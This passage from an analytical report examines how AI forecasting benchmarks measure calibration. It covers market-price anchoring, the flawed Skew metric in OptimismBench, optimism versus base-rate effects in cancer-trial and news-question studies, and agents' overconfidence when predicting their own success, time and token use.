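A forecaster may also score well on market questions with little skill of its own, because entrants on the main leaderboard can see a market price. Bastani and colleagues had themselves reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. They wrote that staying close to the market price works but shows little about a model's underlying abilities.

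Dominus calculated that, on the August scale, a forecaster that submitted every price it was shown would have had an index of 70.9 on market questions. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher. ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models with and without the price. Their median index was 51.5 without it, barely better than always forecasting 0.5, and 68.1 with it, still lower than if they had copied the price exactly.

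As Dominus acknowledges, a forecast close to the price isn't proof of copying, since a good independent forecaster would often agree with the market. The price in the prompt is also ten days older than the one used to set the difficulty. When Dominus asked the institute why it used the later price, it replied that entrants on this leaderboard have tools, so the price on the due date is the appropriate standard for them. That is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't separate a forecaster's own contribution from the market's.

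Subtracting the market's score doesn't separate them either. If all forecasters answer the same questions, the subtraction changes every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, proposes a different test. The test fits two statistical models, one that predicts outcomes from the price alone and one that uses both the price and the forecast, and measures how much adding the forecast improves the logarithmic score.

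Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, adding a standard language model's forecast improved the score by about 0.001 per question after a correction for chance, equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome by a tenth of one percent. For superforecasters, the improvement was about 0.09, or roughly 9 percent. The human figure comes from a single round, and the test is too noisy to rank individual forecasters. The AI figure comes from the benchmark's regular runs of general-purpose models. Agents that outside teams built to do their own research seemed to add somewhat more, but the paper calls that result fragile.

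## Are AI forecasters optimistic or pessimistic in practice?

Published studies have found both optimism and pessimism. *OptimismBench* labels most models optimistic, but an audit of cancer-trial forecasts found that every model gave too low a probability that the trials would finish. Two other studies found that forecast probabilities were too high for events in general, whether welcome or not. The studies used different measures and very different questions, which can explain much of the disagreement.

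### What OptimismBench measures

The 16 models in *OptimismBench* read 60 short invented scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam or a clothing shop thinking of selling online. In one query a model gives the probability of success, from 0 to 100, and in a separate query the probability of failure. The measure of bias, called Skew, is

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

averaged over the scenarios. A positive value counts as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. The averages ran from +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash to −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

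The formula equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so it tests only whether the two answers add up to 100, even though it looks like a comparison between a hopeful estimate and a sober one.

| P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 | Unbiased |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | Unbiased |
| 60 | 55 | +15 | Optimistic |
| 40 | 75 | +15 | Optimistic |
| 70 | 15 | −15 | Pessimistic |

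The first two models' forecasts disagree completely, yet both models score zero. The fourth model gives failure almost twice the probability it gives success, yet it counts as optimistic. The last pair is the paper's opening example, about a startup. The paper's formula classifies that model as pessimistic, although the model gives success a far higher probability than failure.

A little algebra shows what Skew does measure. If the true chance of success is q, the error on the first question is P(success) − q and the error on the second is P(failure) − (100 − q). When the two errors are added, q cancels and the sum is Skew. Half of Skew is therefore a level bias, the average amount by which the model overstates whichever outcome the question mentions. Optimism would be the first error minus the second, which is

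P(success) − P(failure) + 100 − 2q.

Here q doesn't cancel, and nobody knows q for an invented scenario.

The two answers are still informative separately. The paper reports them for six models, from a pilot with five runs per question. The last column below subtracts half of the Skew from the success estimate, which leaves a pair of answers that adds up to 100.

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Adjusted P(success) |
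|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

Haiku and Gemini Pro, both labelled optimistic, are no more hopeful than Sonnet, which is labelled pessimistic. We can compare them this way because all the models were given the same scenarios, so q is the same for each. Gemini Flash appears about five points more hopeful than Gemini Pro, though gaps of a point or two mean little in a pilot of this size.

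These answers can't show whether any of the models is too hopeful, because the scenarios have no right answers. The paper calls Sonnet's failure estimates nearly accurate because they average close to 50, but the designers chose scenarios for which anything from 20 to 80 would be reasonable.

Reading Skew as a level bias also changes how other results in the paper should be interpreted. When the researchers warned GPT-5.4 about optimism and told it to compensate, about two thirds of its Skew remained, which they took as a sign that the bias is deeply ingrained. But a model that followed the warning perfectly would lower its success estimates and raise its failure estimates by the same amount, leaving its Skew unchanged.

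The paper also compares eleven models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. Skew fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen pairs and rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama pairs. This training changes how far the two answers' sum exceeds 100, but the results are weak evidence that it makes a model more or less optimistic.

Skew is a fault that matters to users. On this evidence, GPT-5.4-mini's forecasts are 6 or 7 points too high whether a user asks only about success or only about failure. Someone who asks only about success would therefore call the model optimistic, while someone who asks only about failure would call it pessimistic.

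### Cancer trials

Forecasts with real outcomes avoid this problem. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models for the probability that each of 675 Phase 3 cancer trials (large, late-stage tests of a treatment) would run to completion. Of these, 75.4 percent did. The bottom row of the table shows a constant forecast equal to the completion rate of earlier trials.

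| Forecaster | Mean forecast | Mean signed error | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.658 | −0.096 | 0.096 | 0.101 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.714 | −0.040 | 0.064 | 0.129 | 0.123 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.694 | −0.060 | 0.083 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.673 | −0.081 | 0.219 | 0.223 | 0.148 |
| Earlier completion rate | 0.842 | +0.088 | 0.087 | 0.193 | |

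All four models underpredicted completion, and Claude, which had the best Brier score, underpredicted it the most. Three of the four still beat the constant forecast easily. DeepSeek did not, because it forecast exactly 0 or 100 percent for 85 percent of the trials.

A model's calibration error equals the size of its mean signed error only if the gaps in all the bins have the same sign. For Claude both are 0.096, so its forecasts were too low across the whole scale. DeepSeek's calibration error is much larger than its mean signed error, so many of its forecasts must have been far too high and even more far too low.

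The result depends partly on which trials are included. Fezzi also scored the same forecasts after removing every stopped trial except those explicitly stopped for efficacy or futility, which raised the completion rate to 94 percent. The error on a stopped trial can only be positive or zero, so removing some of these trials makes the average error more negative. Claude's forecasts are then at least 0.12 too low, and none of the four models beats a constant forecast any more.

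It is much less certain that the models are pessimistic about future trials. Nearly all the trials in this test had finished before the models' training data ended (DeepSeek gives no end date), so the models may have recalled them. When Fezzi showed the models only a trial's design, they returned the exact registry number for 43 to 69 percent of the trials. Their recall was also biased towards failure. Of the trials that Claude recalled as stopped, 30 percent had been completed, and for DeepSeek it was 53 percent. False recall could therefore account for some of the underprediction.

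The records also listed the number of patients who had actually enrolled, which was a clue because it is often low for trials that stopped early. A model that gave too much weight to a low number would predict early stopping too often.

Fezzi also tested the models on 136 trials whose status became final after GPT-5.5's training data ended. Discrimination was 0.57 to 0.72 on these trials, down from 0.72 to 0.90 on the main set without the enrolment figures. The later trials are a better test of forecasting, but discrimination measures only how well the models separate trials that stopped from those that didn't, so it can't show whether the models still expected too many to stop.

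Completion is also an imperfect proxy for good news. Some trials stop early because the treatment plainly works, and many completed trials show that the treatment doesn't work.

### Too many yeses

On more general questions, models' probabilities have usually been too high instead. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that three older models overestimated probabilities on its 568 Metaculus questions, by 0.071 for Claude Sonnet, 0.118 for GPT-4o and 0.140 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The questions had all already resolved, but this probably doesn't explain the result, since extra questions that resolved yes early would make forecasts look too low.

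Memorization probably lowered the models' measured error. On 154 of the questions, all three models came within 0.05 of the right answer, which suggests that they had memorized it. Without those questions, GPT-4o's average error would be at least 0.14.

The errors look more like a lean towards "yes" than a lean towards good news. Averaged over the three models, forecasts were too high in all five topics that the study compared, from 0.07 in geopolitics to 0.25 in technology. Many geopolitical questions are about wars and crises, and overestimating those is hardly optimistic. (The technology figure comes from only 24 questions.)

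Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, found a similar lean under better conditions. Their AI agents wrote 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025, based on news articles and company forecasts. The models made their forecasts up to about ten weeks before the deadlines, and the researchers resolved the questions only after every deadline had passed. Only 29 percent resolved yes, but the five models' average forecasts were between 37 and 42 percent, which is 8 to 13 percentage points too high.

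This level bias was a large part of the models' miscalibration. Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score, 0.134, with a reliability term of 0.013. Forecasts that are too high by an average of at least 0.08 add at least 0.006 to that term, which is nearly half of it. Mistakes in resolving the questions don't seem to be the cause. AI agents also resolved the questions, but a human forecaster who checked 100 of their answers found only one wrong yes and one wrong no.

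### Who writes the questions, and when

One type of question may explain some of this lean. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution will carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolve to no. Their examples include European Union policy deadlines and the ratification of a labour agreement at Canada Post. Institutions move more slowly than their announcements suggest.

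Announced plans belong to a slow decay class, as defined earlier, but are easy to mistake for a fast one. Suppose they make up a quarter of a question set, and a model gives them an average probability of 0.40 when only 5 percent happen in time. They would raise the whole set's mean signed error by about 0.09, even if the model's other forecasts were right. Over a three-year horizon, forecasts for the same plans could easily be too low. Bosse and colleagues didn't count these questions or score them separately, so their contribution to the error in that study is unknown.

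Questions that researchers write afterwards can have the opposite effect. Researchers generate the questions for some backtests from news reports of the period being tested. Paleka and colleagues point out that news favours events that happened and rarely reports those that didn't. Suppose 100 questions could have been asked in advance, and 30 would have resolved yes. If the news later covers all 30 events but only half of the 70 non-events, the generated set has 30 yeses and 35 noes. A forecaster that correctly gave each original question a probability of 0.30 would then look 0.16 too low.

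Companies that fail create a related gap. A company that closes early in the year gets little coverage afterwards, so few generated questions will be about its later revenue, even though forecasters could reasonably have been asked about it beforehand.

A well-known set of this type is Daily Oracle, which Dai and colleagues generated from daily news. They altered some questions so that the answer became no. This balances the answers, but it means the researchers decide how often "yes" is correct. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90 percent of the questions are too specific for anybody to have asked in advance. One example is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues also found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly by using shortcuts in the questions.

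### News and instructions

The information a model receives can also push its forecasts in one direction. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions from prediction markets, first without news and then with up to ten news excerpts. One question asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150 percent by the end of June 2025. Without news, a model correctly predicted no. After reading headlines that such tariffs were likely, it predicted yes. News reports discuss what might happen far more than what will probably stay the same, so relying on them could be one source of the lean towards yes.

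The study's examples are more useful than its scores. Each topic had only 25 questions, so a single answer changes accuracy by four percentage points. GPT-4.1's Brier score on the geopolitical questions is also too high for its accuracy. Without news, it got 88 percent of them right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If a model's probabilities agree with its yes-or-no answers, a correct answer scores at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1, so the Brier score can't exceed 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. Most likely, the model sometimes reported its confidence in a "no" and the researchers scored that number as the probability of a "yes". We therefore can't tell the direction of the errors from the study's scores.

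Instructions can push forecasts the other way. Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This should lower forecasts on questions where "yes" means a change. An average error measured with such a prompt depends on both the model and the prompt, so another developer's bot could use the same model and have an average error of the opposite sign.

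### Accuracy can fade without a change of sign

Several studies report how AI forecasts change with time, but most measure accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which language models forecast events on the prediction market Kalshi at several times before each event resolves. The models receive recent news and the current market price. The published results cover 23 models and 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sports.

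Forecasts generally improved as the events approached. Several leading models had better Brier scores than the market price well before an event, but the market scored better close to resolution because traders reacted faster to breaking news. Across all forecasts made more than three hours before resolution, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error.

These curves can't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. For example, three otherwise perfect forecasters would have the same curve if one were always 0.1 too high, another were always 0.1 too low, and the third were 0.1 too low at long lead times and 0.1 too high at short ones. Each of these errors adds exactly 0.01 to the expected Brier score at every lead time. Reacting slowly to news doesn't imply a direction either, because a slow forecaster is too low on events that the news has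 made likely and too high on events it has made unlikely.

For many sports questions, even the mean signed error would reveal little. Thirty teams compete for the NBA championship and one wins. If a forecaster's probabilities for the thirty teams add up to 1, its mean signed error is zero whichever team wins. Like Skew, the mean signed error on such a set tests only whether the probabilities are coherent. Events in Prophet Arena have an average of 53 yes-or-no markets each. Not all of these are mutually exclusive, but the mean signed error over all the markets would still partly measure coherence.

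Daily Oracle measures how models' accuracy changes as their training data ages. Over about four years of questions, accuracy fell by 21.5 percent on true-or-false questions and by 11.3 percent on multiple-choice ones. Supplying news articles reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Old training data puts only the model at a disadvantage, whereas a longer forecast horizon makes an event harder for anybody to predict.

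The decline in accuracy doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low. If a model used to get 80 true-or-false questions right out of 100 and now gets 63, the 17 extra mistakes could be false yeses, false noes or a mixture. Outdated knowledge can push errors in one direction when something has been changing steadily. If a model's data on a share index ends two years ago, before a long rise, the model will probably give too low a probability that the index is above a certain level. But if the question is whether the index is below that level, the same outdated data will make the forecast too high.

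There is much less evidence on whether AI forecasts are optimistic or pessimistic at different horizons. For example, in the cancer survival study described earlier, GPT-5.6-Sol became too pessimistic at long horizons, but this result is for one model in one field.

### What recalibration corrects

If all AI forecasters had the same lean, a single correction would improve them all. Metaculus tested Platt scaling, the slope-and-intercept correction described earlier, on bots' forecasts from its tournaments in the first half of 2025. The average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions (p < 0.001 for both). The gain on yes-or-no questions is about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on Bosse and colleagues' questions.

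The improvement could have come from correcting a level bias, changing the slope, or both. If it came entirely from correcting a level bias, the bots' forecasts would have been about 0.13 too high or too low on average, because 0.13² is about 0.016.

In the cancer trials, Claude's and DeepSeek's forecasts were miscalibrated in very different ways. Recalibration improved Claude's Brier score by 0.010, and correcting its level bias accounts for 0.009 (0.096²) of that. DeepSeek's score improved by 0.075, but correcting its level bias accounts for only 0.007. Nearly all of the improvement came from making its extreme forecasts more moderate.

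Developers disagree about these corrections. *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers Spring 2026*, a summary of 37 responses, lists recalibration and extremizing (moving forecasts away from 50 percent) as contested. Both sides may be right about their own bots, because bots differ in how many forecasts they average. A single forecast can need the opposite correction from an average of many, as in the earlier example of random errors.

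Corrections also may not transfer between question sets. Suppose a developer learned from the cancer trials to raise every forecast by 0.1, then did so on questions like those of Bosse and colleagues, where forecasts were already about 0.1 too high. The correction would double the error and raise its contribution to the Brier score from 0.01 to 0.04.

### Does the sign follow the base rate?

The next table compares the studies that report a direction for language models on general or medical questions.

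| Study | Models | Questions | Time to resolution | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OptimismBench* | 16, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 60 invented scenarios | None, as nothing resolves | Skew | 14 positive, 2 negative |
| Fezzi | 4, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 675 cancer trials, 75% completed | No fixed deadline, nearly all already finished | Mean signed error | −0.10 to −0.04 |
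| Bosse and colleagues | 5, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 1,499 generated questions, 29% yes | Up to about ten weeks | Mean signed error | +0.08 to +0.13 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 568 Metaculus questions | Mixed, all already resolved | Mean signed error | +0.07 to +0.14 |

In the studies with real outcomes, whether forecasts were too high or too low seems to depend on how often the events happen. Forecasts were too low for the cancer trials, most of which were completed, and too high for the generated questions, most of which resolved no. The Metaculus set probably fits this pattern too, since about 30 percent of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve yes. The simulated-world tests described earlier showed the same pattern within a single study, with forecasts too high for rare events and too low for the rest.

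Even a forecaster with no tendency towards optimism or pessimism would produce this pattern if its average forecast changed less between question sets than the real frequency does. This explanation is only a hypothesis, because the studies used different models, subjects and horizons, any of which could affect the sign of the bias. It also can't fully explain an individual model's forecasts. DeepSeek's forecasts for the cancer trials, for example, were too low on average, but most of them were extreme.

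The cancer trials can't show whether a forecaster is pessimistic or underestimates differences in frequency. Completion is both welcome and common, so both explanations predict forecasts that are too low. Forecasts of welcome events that rarely happen, and of unwelcome events that usually do, would distinguish the two. A pessimistic forecaster would be too low on the welcome events and too high on the unwelcome ones. A forecaster that underestimates differences in frequency would make the opposite errors.

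The evidence is far too narrow to show that AI forecasters are optimistic or pessimistic in general. Five models from 2025 overestimated how often a set of news-related events would happen within about ten weeks, and four models from 2026 underestimated how often a set of past cancer trials had been completed. Neither study breaks these errors down by horizon, so each average could hide overestimates at short horizons and underestimates at long ones, or the reverse.

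## What changes when an AI system predicts its own performance?

An evaluator can give an AI agent the same task thirty times, which is impossible with a war or an election. The share of attempts that succeed estimates the agent's true probability of success on that task, and results usually arrive within hours. Self-predictions are therefore easier to score than forecasts about the world. Scoring them can still produce contradictory verdicts, because an agent's chance of success usually falls as tasks get longer or harder. Task length here takes the place of calendar time in the earlier examples.

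### Short tasks and long ones

Studies of agents often use "overconfidence" to mean the average stated probability of success minus the actual success rate. This is the mean signed error, and a positive value is also optimism, because users want the agent to succeed.

Suppose an agent's true chance of success halves with each additional hour a skilled person would need for the task. The agent lowers its stated confidence on longer tasks, but not by enough.

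| Task length | True success | Stated confidence | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.94 | 0.85 | −0.09 |
| 1 hour | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| 4 hours | 0.06 | 0.40 | +0.34 |

The agent is underconfident on five-minute tasks and overconfident on longer ones, so whether it appears underconfident or overconfident overall depends on the benchmark's mix of task lengths. With nine five-minute tasks for every one-hour task, the mean signed error is −0.07. With equal numbers of all three lengths, it is +0.13.

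Like the earlier forecaster that used hazard rates of 0.3 and 0.08, this agent ranks tasks correctly by difficulty, but its probabilities are too close together.

### Does success really halve?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the halving rule to explain data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mainly in software and related fields, and measured how long people took to do them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks that took people 59 minutes, which METR calls its 50 percent time horizon. If the hazard of failure is constant per minute of human working time, this horizon is a half-life, and

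horizon for success rate p = half-life × ln p / ln 0.5.

The formula gives an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. A constant hazard would make sense if a task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task.

Ord offered the rule as a rough fit to one set of tasks, all of which a computer could score, and had not tested it formally against other curves. He changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted success rates with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^k). The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

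If the agent above had the same one-hour half-life but a k of 0.6, its true success rate would be 0.86 at five minutes and 0.20 at four hours. Its confidence of 0.85 on short tasks would then be almost exactly right. Because the verdict on the agent depends on k, an evaluator should compare confidence with measured success at each task length, not with a fitted curve.

Even if the Weibull curve fits, the hazard may not fall within any single task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which can make the overall hazard fall, as with the released prisoners described earlier. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that constant hazards can produce any curve of the type METR fits if the 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent one. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*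 (2025), reports 80 percent horizons that are four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones, so its data are compatible with constant hazards.

If every task has a constant hazard, the task length at which four attempts all succeed half the time should be four times shorter than the length at which a single attempt succeeds half the time. Zhao cites another team's estimate that the four-attempt length is only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Taken at face value, this estimate means that the hazard rises as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

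That reading assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Squaring the 24-step success rate predicts a success rate of about 76 percent on 48 steps, but Zhao's figures imply that the real rate was at most 22 percent. An agent that predicted its success on long tasks from its results on short ones would have been badly overconfident, even if it remembered those results perfectly.

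The early steps also became harder for a second model, gpt-oss-20b. But these are artificial tasks and fairly small models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to software work.

### Score, rank and certainty

Psychologists have used "overconfidence" for several different errors. In *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) separated three:

- **Overestimation** is believing that one's own score is higher than it is.
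- **Overplacement** is believing that one ranks higher than one does.
- **Overprecision** is being too sure that one's estimate is right, for example by giving ranges that are too narrow.

As a task gets harder, overestimation tends to rise and overplacement tends to fall. People typically overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. But they tend to believe they did worse than others on hard tests and better on easy ones.

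Moore and Healy argue that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so both estimates stay close to what they expected before the test, especially the estimate for others. Suppose everyone expects a score of 6 out of 10, then moves halfway from 6 to the truth when estimating their own score but only a quarter of the way when estimating other people's.

| Test | Everyone's real score | Estimate of own score | Estimate of others' score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
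|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 7.5 | 6.75 | −1.5 | +0.75 |
| Hard | 2 | 4 | 5 | +2 | −1 |

The agent in the task-length example shows the hard–easy effect in its estimates of its own success. Its confidence alone can't show whether it would also rank itself too low on long tasks. Grouping tasks by length rather than by the agent's results avoids the artefact that Juslin and colleagues found in studies of people.

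A single probability of success also does not distinguish overestimation from overprecision. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.99 to its own success and then fails has both overestimated its performance and been too sure of its answer.

### Before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent estimate another's chance of success at several stages of 100 difficult software tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. Both agents were built on the same model. The estimating agent could read files but not run tests. In one version, its prompt told it to look for bugs before judging the finished work.

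The table gives each model's success rate and average estimate, in percent.

| Model | Actual success | Before | A quarter through | Three quarters through | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35 | 70 | 67 | 47 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 87 | 67 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 58 | 17 | 61 | 47 |

Gemini had the largest gap after the work, predicting 77 percent success when the actual rate was 22 percent. The paper's abstract describes all the results as overconfident, but Claude's estimates three quarters of the way through the work were 10 points too low.

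Whether a forecast is too high or too low can therefore depend on when the evaluator asks for it. A calibrated forecaster's average forecast should not change between stages, by the martingale property described earlier, but Claude's went from 64 to 17 and back to 61. Claude's confidence also fell during the work by similar amounts on attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed, so the drop was nearly useless as a warning.

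Seeing the finished work didn't clearly help either. Discrimination was 0.53 to 0.64 before the work and 0.51 to 0.58 after it, but the differences were not statistically significant. Telling the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates by 12 to 15 points. For GPT, the drop was about the same on correct and incorrect patches (proposed code changes), so subtracting a constant from its estimates would have helped as much. For Gemini and Claude, the drop was larger on incorrect patches, but chance could explain that.

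A constant forecast equal to each model's success rate would have had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The agents' own estimates, made before and after the work, were much worse, with best scores of 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. However, the constant forecast uses success rates that were known only after the work was done.

A smaller test, with 25 patches, is relevant to overplacement. GPT gave its own patches an average probability of 0.74 and Gemini's 0.51. Gemini gave its own patches 0.72 and GPT's 0.91. Kaddour and colleagues interpret the gap in GPT's estimates as a preference for its own work. But GPT's success rate on the full set of tasks was 13 percentage points higher than Gemini's, so both models may have correctly ranked GPT's patches higher but exaggerated the difference.

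### Harder tasks and weaker models

If models show a hard–easy effect, they should be more overconfident on a harder benchmark. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two benchmarks of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal, TBLite (100 tasks) and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks). Each model read a task and estimated its probability of success five times before starting. The researchers compared the average estimate with the model's success rate over up to 32 attempts.

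The next table is in percent. Stated confidence is the sum of the success rate and the published overconfidence.

| Model | Benchmark | Success | Stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 73 | 86 | 13 |
| | Terminal-Bench | 62 | 77 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 55 | 77 | 22 |
| | Terminal-Bench | 32 | 56 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 42 | 80 | 38 |
| | Terminal-Bench | 22 | 63 | 41 |

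Overconfidence grew for all three models, as the hard–easy effect predicts, but only by 2 or 3 points. With about 100 tasks in each benchmark, changes that small could be due to chance. The models adjusted for most of the extra difficulty. Tmax-9B's success, for example, fell by about 24 points and its confidence by about 21. The invented agent at the start of this section adjusted much less, lowering its confidence by 20 points when its success fell by 44.

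The differences between models are much larger, and they come mainly from how often the models succeed. On TBLite, stated confidence ranged only from 77 to 86 percent, while success rates ranged from 42 to 73 percent. In one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each predicted an 88 percent chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

Neither study shows underconfidence on easy tasks, the other half of the hard–easy effect. Both report averages over whole benchmarks, and the highest success rate in either is 73 percent. AI systems could be underconfident on five-minute tasks without this showing up in the averages.

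### Training on outcomes

Training can reduce these errors. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. At each step, the agent chose an action and stated the probability that it would complete the task. The training rewarded the agent for completing the task and for a good Brier score on each stated probability.

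Over all steps, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 in four versions of the training. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20 percent. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16.

The average success rate an agent should predict depends on whether the evaluator counts attempts or steps. About 20 percent of attempts succeeded, but only 5.7 percent of steps belonged to successful attempts, which implies that failed attempts lasted about four times as long as successful ones. An agent that always predicted a 0.20 chance of success would have no average error over attempts but would be 0.14 too high on average over steps.

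Long failed attempts also make forecasts look more skilled than they are. Across all steps, a rule that ranked steps only by how early they came separated successes from failures at least as well as the trained agent's confidence did. An attempt that is still going after many steps is usually failing, so the rule works without any information about the task. Pooling forecasts with different deadlines inflated resolution in much the same way.

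Hathidara removed most of this effect by looking only at the first three steps, where discrimination rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second simulator, TextWorld, it did get better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task during the first few steps. Each version had only one training run, so the ranking of the versions means little.

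### Asking about effort

Asking an agent about something other than its chances of success might also reveal those chances. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 language models answer questions from 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10. The ratings covered confidence, effort, ability, understanding and three qualities closer to emotion, such as pleasantness.

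Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted mistakes at least as well as confidence did, with a high effort rating indicating a likely mistake. Effort worked best on tasks that needed reasoning, while confidence and ability worked best on recalling facts. For each model, the best of the seven ratings was on average 7 to 10 percentage points better than confidence at discriminating between correct and incorrect answers. That figure slightly overstates the advantage, because the researchers picked the best rating after seeing the results.

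Bhattacharyya and colleagues also describe effort as the least over-optimistic rating, but this result is harder to interpret because an effort rating of 7 isn't a probability of success. They converted the ratings to a common scale and treated them as probabilities, so the sign of the error depends partly on that conversion. Their finding about discrimination doesn't depend on the conversion, because it uses only the order of the ratings.

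### Time and tokens

Agents can also forecast how long they will work and how many tokens they will use. The number of tokens largely determines the cost. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take, then timed the agents on those tasks in separate sessions. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to predict their response times in seconds on 68 shorter tasks. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models inspect 500 software repairs and estimate how many tokens each repair would need.

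| Study | Forecast | Model | Typical forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | Working time | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.3 |
| | | GPT-6 Astra | 1.4 |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 |
| Garikaparthi | Response time | GPT-5 | 6.1 |
| | | GPT-4o | 3.6 |
| | | Qwen3-8B | 0.78 |
| | | OLMo3-7B | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Tokens | All eight models | Below 1 |

The stronger models overestimated their running time, just as they usually overestimate their success. Overestimating time is pessimistic because users want short running times, whereas overestimating success is optimistic. The models also underestimated their token use, which is optimistic because users want low costs. Calling them "optimistic" without naming the quantity would therefore be wrong about time.

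The errors may have separate causes. Garikaparthi suggests that models know from their training data how long people take but have no direct knowledge of their own speed. Models underestimated token use most for input, the text they read. A coding agent rereads the growing record of its work at every round, so its input can reach millions of tokens. Having the same agent predict its success, time and token use on the same tasks would show whether the errors occur together, but none of the three studies did this.

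AI systems can also overestimate their time on easy tasks and underestimate it on hard ones. OLMo3-7B's forecasts were 1.79 times the actual time on easy tasks but 0.39 times on very hard ones. For the three newer agents, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted a line to the logarithms of forecast and actual time, which separates a steady overestimate from forecasts that vary too little. The slopes were 0.89 for Fable and Sol and 1.12 for Astra, all close to the ideal of 1. Sol's error was therefore mostly a steady overestimate.

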